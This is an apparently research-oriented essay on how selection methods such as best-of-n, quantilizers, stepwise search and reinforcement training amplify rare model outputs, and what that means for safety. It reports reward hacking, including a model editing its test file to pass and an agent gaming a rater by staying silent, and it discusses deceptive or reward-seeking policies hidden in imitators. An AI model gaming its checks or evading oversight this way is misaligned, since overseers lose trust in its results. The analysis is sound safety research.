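The safety argument for imitation relies on catastrophic outputs being rare, so it matters how much selection can raise their probability. The amplification cap limits this increase in the worst case. It is the largest factor by which a procedure can multiply the probability of any output of the base model. KL divergence averages over all the outputs the procedure returns, so it can be small even when the cap is large.

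### The amplification cap of best-of-n

Let S be any set of outputs, such as all workable plans for a certain crime, and let ε be the probability that one sample from the base model falls in S. Best-of-n can return an output from S only if at least one of its n draws falls in S, so

P(best-of-n returns an output in S) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. The proof doesn't depend on the verifier, so the bound holds even if an adversary designed the verifier to prefer harmful outputs. If the base model writes a certain kind of harmful plan once in a billion answers, best-of-256 will return one at most about once in four million.

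In the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, best-of-n makes an output at percentile u of the verifier's ranking n · u^(n−1) times as probable, so only outputs at the very top gain the full factor of n. At n = 256, the factor is 256 at the top and about 20 at the 99th percentile, and it falls below 1 at about the 98th. Best-of-256 therefore makes about 98 percent of the model's outputs less likely, including any harmful output that the verifier scores poorly.

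Solving hard problems also requires a large cap. To raise the success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 90 percent, any method, whether search or training, must make correct answers 900 times as probable. A search for one-in-a-million solutions needs a cap near a million, which would allow a one-in-a-billion harmful output to appear once in a thousand answers if the verifier scored it highly enough.

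Some gains take much less optimization pressure. Forcing Olmo-3-7B to start its answers with the best opening that Wang and colleagues found nearly doubled its MATH-500 score, though it makes answers with that opening only about seven times as probable.

### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from averaging the logarithm of the factor n · u^(n−1) over the returned outputs:

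∫₀¹ n · u^(n−1) · log(n · u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is the logarithm of the cap. The second term is always below 1 and appears because most returned outputs are somewhat below the top.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their simplest counterexample uses a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. Even if best-of-n returns 1 every time, its divergence from the model is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

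In another example, the model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely.

| Samples (n) | Formula (nats) | Actual divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 9.2 |

The distribution barely changes until the search draws enough samples to find the rare output, and then it changes a lot. Someone who measured the divergence only up to 1,000 samples would have little warning of the later change.

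The formula is accurate when the samples are nearly all different and the scorer can rank them. If no single output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Any particular long solution has a tiny probability, so with a fine-grained scorer the error is usually negligible. A pass/fail verifier gives many answers the same score, so the formula can be far too high. If a share s of answers pass, the divergence never exceeds log(1/s), however many samples the search draws.

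Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that reinforcement training moved further from the starting model than search did. They used this formula, and because it is loose, the real difference may be larger than they reported.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the verifier scores the output of best-of-n higher than a single sample from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Samples (n) | Highest possible win rate (%) | Divergence at most (nats) | Amplification cap |
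|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88.9 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 256 | 99.6 | 4.5 | 256 |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 8.2 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 12.8 | 1,000,000 |

Going from 256 samples to a million hardly changes the win rate and less than triples the divergence, but it raises the cap almost 4,000-fold. On a problem the model often solves, the extra samples help little and make it possible to select much rarer outputs.

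### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a built-in cap on optimization pressure. It ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests a base distribution in which each action has the probability that a person would take it. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose from the highest-scoring tenth of what people would do.

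Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition and proves that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was. Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, and Q the quantilizer's distribution:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) · c(x) = E_p[c]/q

A quantilizer limits expected harm even if nobody knows the cost function or includes it in the score. If people's ordinary actions cause an average of $5 of harm that the score doesn't include, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $50 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $500. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that guarantees the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

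The guarantee holds only if the unscored effects of actions are all harms. Suppose half of the actions in the base distribution have an unscored benefit of 100 and the other half do unscored harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the score ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 100 every time. Carey proves that when unscored benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

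Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although its designer wanted it to keep moving. The quantilizers were networks that learned to imitate the top fraction q of recorded human play. In all three tasks, a reinforcement-trained agent exploited the score and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence about the method's practical difficulties than about the theorem.

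Best-of-n can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of n, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so its expected cost is likewise at most n times that of the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1 percent of the base distribution, while the best of 100 samples comes from there 63 percent of the time. Best-of-100 also diverges less from the base distribution, by at most 3.6 nats compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer.

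Rejection sampling with a fixed score threshold gives an exact quantilizer, where q is the share of outputs that reach the threshold. Its cap is 1/q, so it depends on how strict the threshold is, not on how many draws a particular search needs. If a proof checker accepts one answer in a million, the cap is a million even when the first answer passes.

### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

One objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a limited output. If 1/q strategies are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, a perfect maximizer that can only output one of the numbers will pick the best strategy, which will typically be about as good as one from the top fraction q. The number takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits for q = 0.001. On this view, a quantilizer is no safer than a powerful maximizer that can send only a short message, and critics doubt that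 this restriction is enough to make an AI system safe.

For best-of-n, the equivalence is almost literal. Choosing one of 256 samples takes 8 bits, and choosing one of a million takes about 20. But the harm a maximizer can do with 8 bits depends on the samples. If they are 256 answers that ordinary people might have written, the maximizer can do no worse than pick the most harmful one. The objection is therefore strong when the base distribution covers all possible strategies, and much weaker when it accurately describes human behaviour.

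### Selection at every step

Suppose a solution has 20 steps. A search can draw eight whole solutions and return the best, or it can draw eight candidates for each step and keep the best one before moving on. Either way, the model writes 160 steps. Selecting among whole solutions can make a given solution up to eight times as probable. Selecting at each step can make each step up to eight times as probable given the steps before it, and these factors multiply to as much as 8^20 for the whole solution.

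| | Best of 8 whole solutions | Best of 8 at each of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 160 | 160 |
| Bits of choice | 3 | 60 |
| Divergence at most (nats) | 1.2 | 24.1 |
| Amplification cap | 8 | 8²⁰, about 10¹⁸ |

The divergence figure for stepwise selection follows from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues, which multiplies the best-of-n formula by the average number of blocks. A search that chose among whole solutions would have to draw about 10¹⁸ of them to reach the same cap.

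This compounding makes process verifiers attractive. In the earlier example, the model gets each of twenty steps right 10 percent of the time. The best of eight whole solutions is correct about 8 times in 10²⁰. With a perfect step verifier, choosing the best of eight candidates at each step produces a correct solution about once in 80,000 attempts, and choosing the best of 32 does so about half the time.

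Stepwise selection can also build a harmful plan out of ordinary steps. The model might write each step of a twenty-step plan 10 percent of the time, yet produce the whole plan only once in 10²⁰ samples. The safety argument relies on the whole plan being rare, and stepwise selection can remove that protection without ever choosing an unusual step. The verifier would have to favour the harmful continuation at nearly every step. Random errors would almost never do this, but a consistent preference might, such as always scoring steps higher when they gain money or access.

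MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes 20 decisions in a row can make a sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, unless it ranks whole sequences instead of single decisions.

Beam search is less extreme than keeping only the best of 16 candidates at each step, though both can use the same number of tokens. A search can't return an output it never generated, so the probability of returning an output is at most the average number of copies of it the search generates. The version Snell and colleagues used starts with 16 first steps and then writes four continuations of each survivor. Over 20 steps, it can therefore make an output at most 16 · 4¹⁹, or about 4 × 10¹², times as likely as it is in a single sample from the model. The limit for keeping only the best of 16 at each step is about 10²⁴.

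All these figures are upper limits. If a verifier scored steps at random, stepwise selection would not change the distribution, however high the limit.

### The limit that search shares with reinforcement training

With a pass/fail verifier, best-of-n and reinforcement training approach the same distribution. Suppose that a share s of the base model's answers pass. Under the penalized training objective, the ideal model makes each passing answer more probable by the factor

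e^(1/β) / (s · e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

Best-of-n, with ties broken at random, makes each passing answer more probable by the factor

(1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

As the penalty β shrinks to zero, or as n grows, both factors approach 1/s and the probability of a failing answer goes to zero. In both cases the limit is the base distribution conditioned on passing. This distribution multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 1/s, and its divergence from the base distribution is log(1/s). If 1 percent of answers pass, the cap is 100 and the divergence is 4.6 nats. The ideal reinforcement-trained model would thus be a quantilizer with q = s.

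The penalty has to shrink towards zero without reaching it, because training with no penalty can collapse onto a single passing answer, even if that answer is an exploit.

With graded scores, the two methods have different targets because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, while the penalized objective also depends on how far apart the scores are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that ordinary best-of-n with a fixed n is not generally guaranteed to approximate the penalized optimum. Soft best-of-n does have this guarantee, and its divergence from that optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

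Even when the reward is pass or fail, real training does not match the ideal conditioned distribution. That distribution would solve every problem that the base model ever solves, but the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested failed to solve some of those problems. Training also changes weights that the model uses for all problems, so the pressure on one problem depends on what the model learned from the others.

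*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that training can make practically unreachable outputs common. In the twenty-step example, training makes a correct solution more than 10¹⁹ times as probable. Someone who uses best-of-n caps how much more probable any output can become by choosing n before the search starts, but a developer who trains a model has no comparable number in advance.

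### Small shifts that do harm, and large ones that don't

Developers often use a KL penalty as a safeguard, assuming that a model that stays close to its starting point will stay safe. Wahi uses an exact example with five possible outputs to show why this can fail. Their base probabilities are 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Scorer A overrates the two rarest outputs, while Scorer B overrates the most common one, which is worthless.

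| Selection | Divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.31 |
| Scorer A, best of 8 | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| Scorer A, unlimited samples | 5.3 | 0.10 |
| Scorer B, unlimited samples | 0.7 | 0.00 |

The smallest shift has the worst result because the scorer wrongly favors an output the model already produces often, so selecting it changes the output distribution only slightly. A large shift can also be harmless. If a model has a million equally good and equally likely ways to word an answer, always using the same one produces a divergence of 13.8 nats.

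A small divergence limits how much worse the verifier's average error can get. If the verifier's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that a divergence of d nats changes the average error by at most M · √(d/2). With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats changes it by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound equals M, the full width of the range, so it no longer rules anything out. The divergence formula for best-of-n passes 2 nats at about 20 samples.

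Averages such as divergence are especially uninformative about rare catastrophes, so the amplification cap is a better measure for them. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes a divergence of only 0.15 nats if nothing else changes. Best-of-256 can have a divergence of 4.5 nats, thirty times as much, but it can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 256, which would raise the disaster's probability to only about one in four million.

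In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a KL penalty did little to prevent reward hacking. They gave a small model arithmetic puzzles along with a blank solution file and a test file, and asked it to return both files. The reward depended only on whether the returned solution passed the returned test, so the model could earn it by altering the test. Before reinforcement training, they fine-tuned the model on example answers, a tenth of which contained this exploit. They then trained it with GRPO, setting the KL penalty coefficient β to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The rate of reward hacking, measured as passing the returned test but failing the original, was above 96 percent at every setting.

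Damani and colleagues say the penalty failed to prevent the exploit because it compares tokens, whereas the exploit is a property of the whole answer. That explanation is incomplete, because the expected divergences at each token add up to the divergence between whole answers. The penalties were also very small. If the fine-tuned model used the exploit in 10 percent of its answers, as often as it appeared in the fine-tuning examples, using it every time would produce a divergence of 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. A much larger β might have worked better, but in their story-writing experiment stronger penalties also reduced the gains in reward.

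The result is also good evidence that real training departs from its ideal. Before training, the model solved roughly 20 percent of the puzzles honestly. Honest solutions pass the test, so conditioning on passing cannot make them less frequent, and the ideal optimum would hack at most about 80 percent of the time. Best-of-n with the same faulty test should also stay within that limit, because it keeps honest solutions and exploits in their original proportions on each puzzle. Nobody ran the best-of-n comparison, and the experiment used one small model on one task.

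Damani and colleagues reduced hacking to 1 percent by adding a second reward for resembling the example answers. They trained another model to tell the example answers from the generated ones, and rewarded answers that both passed the test and looked like examples.

A penalty for departing from an imitator's behavior also depends on what the imitator knows. Cohen and colleagues describe the penalty's principle as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". If the imitator has not learned to rule out an action, the penalty for it can be small even if no person would ever take it. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action substantial probability only when the evidence clearly supports it and otherwise asks a person for help. This changes the principle to "Don't do anything I might never do". In an extreme case, such an imitator could assign zero probability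 to every action and leave every decision to the person.

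## Whether the rare outputs of an imitative model are safe to select

On problems that the model rarely solves, a search needs many samples, and a large batch may include rare harmful outputs. If the model writes a correct answer once in 10,000 samples, a search needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of drawing one. Suppose the model also writes a certain harmful output once in 100,000 samples, and the verifier gives that output the top score. The search then returns the harmful output about 26 percent of the time. If the model writes it only once in a billion samples, the search returns it about 0.003 percent of the time.

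These results depend only on how rare harmful outputs are compared with useful ones. Let g be the probability of a useful answer and h the probability of a harmful one, both small. A search large enough to find a useful answer 95 percent of the time draws a harmful one with probability

1 − 0.05^(h/g)

| Harmful outputs per useful answer | Harmful output returned if it scores highest | Harmful output returned if both kinds pass |
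|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.001% |

The last column describes a pass/fail verifier that accepts both useful and harmful outputs, with a search that returns the first accepted output. In either case, selection is safe only if harmful outputs are much rarer than useful ones or the verifier can tell them apart. A verifier that rejects 99 percent of harmful outputs moves a problem from the second row to the fourth.

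Even at the lowest rate, a company that ran a million such searches would get about 30 harmful outputs. Testing also can't easily establish that harmful outputs are rare enough. To be 95 percent confident that their rate is below one in a billion, testers would have to find none in about three billion samples.

Whether harder problems worsen the ratio of bad outputs to real solutions depends on the kind of bad output. If causing a particular harm takes the same skill as solving the problem, plus bad intentions, harmful outputs and solutions become rarer together. Shortcuts do worsen the ratio, because faking a result takes no more skill when the real result is hard to get. Suppose the model writes a convincing fake once in a million samples. It then produces one fake for every 10,000 real solutions on a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, but as many fakes as solutions on a problem it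 solves once in a million samples.

### Selecting unusual authors

Adam Jermyn doubts that selection can add ability without adding danger. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he considers a quantilizer built from a language model. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish a task, the model writes many accounts of how that person would do it, and the search returns the best.

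With one sample, the system is about as capable as a random good person, and is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. With many samples, the best answer might come from imitating a biologist more capable than any alive, or a living biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also come from imitating a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. He adds that selection takes a lot of computing power for a small gain, so a larger model might be a better use of the resources.

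Whether selection favours samples that imitate a deceptive AI depends on how much better they are at the task than other samples. Suppose one sample in 100,000 imitates such an AI, and those samples solve the problem half the time.

| Success rate of ordinary samples | Share of correct answers that come from the imitated AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 83% |

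If the imitated AI succeeds only as often as the imitated people do, its share of the successful outputs stays at one in 100,000 no matter how hard the problem is. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect this, which is that a superintelligent character written by a human knows no more than its author. This reason is weaker for a base model like Olmo, which solved far more problems when its opening words led it to imitate machine-written reasoning. Nothing suggests that the machines it imitated were deceptive, but the example shows that selection for success can favour non-human authors.

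Jermyn's other candidates, the unusually capable people, are less worrying and may be quite useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a predictive model of people can write things that nobody in its data could have written, because it can predict that more capable people will exist under certain conditions. Such a model still can't exceed what some conceivable human could do.

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI when the training distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter also thinks that the safety of the training distribution matters more than the tradeoff between filtering and safety. This seems right for small searches, but a distribution that is safe enough to sample from once may not be safe enough to search with 30,000 samples.

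The quantilizer's guarantee holds if the average hidden harm of an action is finite under the base distribution. Another commenter notes that the guarantee disappears if the harm has no upper limit, which is slightly too strong because unlimited harm can still have a finite average. But a finite average may still be too high to be reassuring. If one in a billion of the model's answers is a plan that would kill eight billion people, and someone follows every plan, the average is eight deaths per answer. For a search over 30,000 samples, the guaranteed limit would then be an average of 240,000 deaths per question.

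A third suggestion is to ask only for fairly good research and raise the standard gradually, so the model never jumps from human-like to machine-like behaviour. Jermyn finds this somewhat better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a dangerous AI.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Jermyn's argument concerns who or what the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if every author in the training data were trustworthy. An imitator's limited data can't rule out everything that people would never do.

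Training makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but this puts little limit on what else it might do. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1 percent of the time. KL(human ‖ imitator) is then only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. A penalty for departing from the imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent stays close to human behaviour.

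The full argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out many actions that people would never take.
2. A reinforcement learning agent can make those actions much more probable while staying fairly close to the imitator.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, because "do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple rule.
4. A good imitator favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

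The main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people choose their actions. The imitator gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest program.

Any hypothesis that has predicted people well can be modified by adding an instruction to switch to a reward-seeking policy as soon as some event E happens. Until E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no data from before E can favour one over the other. If the instruction makes the program Δ bits longer, the modified hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. An agent can therefore follow the reward-seeking policy when E first happens while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits in total.

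The length Δ depends mainly on how complicated the reward and the event are to describe, not on how well people behaved in the data or how long the agent goes on acting afterwards. More data helps only because the theorem requires a new event, and the simplest events will already have happened. But this helps very slowly, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

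This theorem is compatible with the earlier-mentioned defence of imitation as probably safe, which Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also worked on. In that defence, they answer Krueger's argument that an imitator might learn to pursue people's goals optimally because that is simpler than pursuing them as a person would. They reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, and that a model which acts like a person in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be curiously cumbersome. This cumbersome hypothesis has so little weight that direct sampling would almost never act on it, but optimization can amplify even a small weight.

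### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model. They had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model Mixtral-8x7B playing the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

The agent also started from Mixtral. Its design let it diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing as well, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and thus more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish this pattern.

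The agent used most of its divergence budget near the beginning of the conversation. Once a few lines had been empty, more empty lines were likely under the base model, so staying silent added little divergence. Silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the 10-nat budget, and more common with the 20-nat budget, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look at total divergence rather than divergence per token.

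GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better (%) | Second teacher judged better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3 | 17.7 |

So more optimization made the teacher worse. Cohen and colleagues also think it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the agent moved further from real human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral indicates. However, they did not measure this, and Mixtral could have learned the pattern from blank forms and broken transcripts in internet text.

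The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. A commenter on a post about the paper compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggests also checking whether a summary of the output looks normal, since a conversation can be strange as a whole even when each token is fairly probable.

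### From reinforcement training to best-of-n

Cohen and colleagues did not study search, so what follows is an inference from their results. Their findings about the imitator's uncertainty apply most directly. An imitative model sometimes produces behaviour that no person would show, and a verifier can select it. This is more likely on unfamiliar problems, where the model has less evidence about what people would do, and which often call for a large search.

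The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many samples a search would need. If an agent always shows some behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must show it at least once in about 22,000 samples on average. For 20 nats, the minimum is once in about 485 million. Best-of-n with tens of thousands of samples could therefore find the 10-nat behaviour, and would return it if it scored highest. Best-of-256 would rarely find it if its rate were near the minimum of one in 22,000.

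The theorem itself is much less worrying for best-of-n. The instruction added in the proof includes code for searching through possible policies, and even 50 characters of ordinary code take up 400 bits. At that length, the theorem guarantees the reward-seeking policy a share of only about 1 in 10¹²⁰, too small for any feasible number of samples to find. The true share could be larger, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the proof gives no reason to think it is large enough to matter.

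A reinforcement learning agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token can accumulate 400 bits of divergence in about 28,000 tokens. Selection at every step can produce the same divergence. Choosing the best of 16 candidates takes 4 bits of choice, so 100 such choices add up to 400 bits, provided that the verifier consistently selects for the same kind of policy. The theorem is therefore more relevant to long tree searches and agents than to choosing among finished answers.

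Earlier selections can also affect the model's behaviour if they remain in its context. In the teaching experiment, the agent had to establish silence only once, and the model then continued the pattern. A search that builds a long conversation from selected replies could have the same effect without changing the model's weights. Starting each search from a fresh prompt avoids this.

### An imitator that asks for help

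The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gives formal results for an imitator that acts in a world where it can't start over. This imitator keeps every hypothesis about people's behaviour that is still plausible enough. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose it has three hypotheses left:

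| | Action A (%) | Action B (%) | Action C (%) | Ask for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 50 | 10 | 40 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 60 percent, so 40 percent of the time the imitator asks a person what to do. If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Designers can make this condition as likely as they want by having the imitator keep more hypotheses, but it then asks for help more often. Requests become rarer with experience, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

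Such an imitator would make search safer too. Best-of-n could raise the probability of a harmful output to at most n times the rate at which people produce it, so the search would never return an output that people never produce. This is again an inference from their theorem about reinforcement learning, but it follows directly from the amplification cap.

Nobody knows how to build the imitator for a real language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. The method could also hinder useful search. Plausible hypotheses tend to disagree about rare solutions to hard problems, so the imitator might ask for help instead of writing one.

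Readers of the paper raised a similar objection. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. When someone defended the plan, a commenter replied that people can judge results well beyond their own abilities. For example, someone might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would not have taken the intermediate steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best that a superhuman AI could achieve.

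### Proofs and plans

How much this matters depends on what the search selects. A proof checker examines the whole proof, and nothing outside the text affects whether the proof is valid. *Provably safe systems* (2023) emphasizes that people can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that produced it. A strange or malicious author therefore doesn't threaten the result, as long as the formal statement means what its users intended.

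*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* discusses questions for which a program can quickly confirm a "yes" by checking a certificate, such as a proof. People could safely use the program's verdict even if the AI supplying the certificate were hostile. Reading the certificate is a separate risk, because the AI could choose which one they see and perhaps influence them through it. A missing certificate would not show that the answer is "no", because the AI might have failed or refused to provide one.

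This second danger is smaller with an imitative model and a pass/fail checker. The checker passes every valid proof, so the search doesn't favour harmful ones. If one valid proof in 1,000 contained something harmful to its readers, the search would return such a proof one time in 1,000, however many samples it drew.

A plan is harder to check because its effects depend on the world as well as on the text. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce its waiting times and selects the plan with the shortest predicted wait. Discharging patients too early might really shorten the wait, so a verifier that predicted waiting times perfectly would still score that plan highly. Better predictions would therefore not prevent the harm to patients. If the early-discharge plan had the shortest predicted wait, a large enough search would almost always return it.

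Programs fall between proofs and plans. A program that passes its tests may still delete files or send data somewhere when people use it. *Provably safe systems* proposes that machines should carry out only actions that have a machine-checked proof of safety. For the hospital, such a proof would require a formal definition of harm to patients and an accurate model of how each policy affects them, and the difficulty would lie in writing these down.

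### Powerful answers without a motive

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post by Veedrac, argues that a text predictor can be dangerous without wanting anything. In its central story, a user asks a very capable model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again to turn each idea into code, and runs the code.

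The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac writes that running it could have led to a crash or an order for a lot of paperclips. In the worst case, copies of the model would have improved the program and one another until they formed a powerful system devoted to paperclips. The model had no plan to become an agent, and suggested the program because it was a good answer to the question. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to open-ended questions, and that agents matter because they are very effective tools.

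A commenter objects that the post presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimization power are less independent than the post implies. The criticism is fair when applied to the worst case, which requires many steps that the story describes but does not show to be likely. The model in the story is also fine-tuned and smarter than any human, so it is not a pure imitator of people.

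The post attributes the model's strong answers to its training and does not discuss choosing among many samples. Still, the story is easier to believe if a search selects answers by their predicted results. A purely imitative model might suggest buying paperclips in nearly every sample and write the program only once in 10,000. If the verifier predicted that the program would get more paperclips, a search over 30,000 samples would probably return it. The program's rarity, which protects someone who draws one sample, would then offer little protection.

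The user's decision not to run the program suggests selecting plans by whether a human approves of the plan itself, rather than by its predicted results. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one participant reasons that an exact copy of a person should count as aligned with that person, and so should an agent that quantilizes from the person's behaviour. The participant accepts that confidence in this might fall as selection gets stronger, and does not endorse the quantilizer approach.

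Selecting from a small number of samples carries little risk if convincing harmful answers are rare. Suppose a reviewer picks the best of 16 answers, and one answer in 100,000 is harmful but convincing enough to win. The reviewer will pick a harmful answer at most 0.016 percent of the time. But 16 samples have a 95 percent chance of including a correct answer only if the model is right at least 17 percent of the time, so this kind of search can't replace reinforcement training on problems the model almost never solves. Drawing 30,000 samples would produce correct answers to many of those problems, but the reviewer would then have a 26 percent chance of picking a harmful answer.

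## Training the model on what search finds

Search adds compute to every question, so developers have an incentive to train its results into the model. The obvious way is to fine-tune the model on the answers the search selected, so that it writes similar ones in a single attempt. Because this changes the weights, the verifier's selections then influence the model even on prompts where nobody runs a search.

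### Sample, filter, fine-tune, repeat

A well-known version of this loop comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model, prompted with a few worked examples, writes a solution to every question.
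2. A program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
3. The model retries the questions it got wrong, this time with the right answer as a hint, and the program keeps the solutions that now reach it.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on all the solutions kept, without the hints.
5. The fine-tuned model becomes the current model for the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5 percent, 35.9 points more than GPT-J prompted with worked examples. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0. On addition, GPT-J initially got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it got 89.5 percent right overall on sums of up to five digits.

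Without the hints, the loop stalls, because a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set. Similarly, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails.

STaR adapts an older method called expert iteration, in which a slow "expert", such as a tree search, improves on the choices of a fast "apprentice" network. The apprentice learns to imitate the improved choices, and the retrained apprentice then replaces the old one inside the expert.

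The loop also works with formal checkers and with a separate teacher model. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a teacher writes reasoning that a logic solver can check, and a student learns to imitate the accepted examples. If all of the teacher's attempts at a problem fail, the student gets no examples for that problem.

### Why imitating accepted answers is a form of reinforcement training

Fine-tuning on accepted answers looks like imitation, but it moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement training with a pass/fail reward. Let π(x) be the model's probability of writing answer x, and let R(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts x and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

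J = Σ π(x) · R(x)

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇π(x) = π(x) · ∇log π(x),

∇J = Σ π(x) · R(x) · ∇log π(x)

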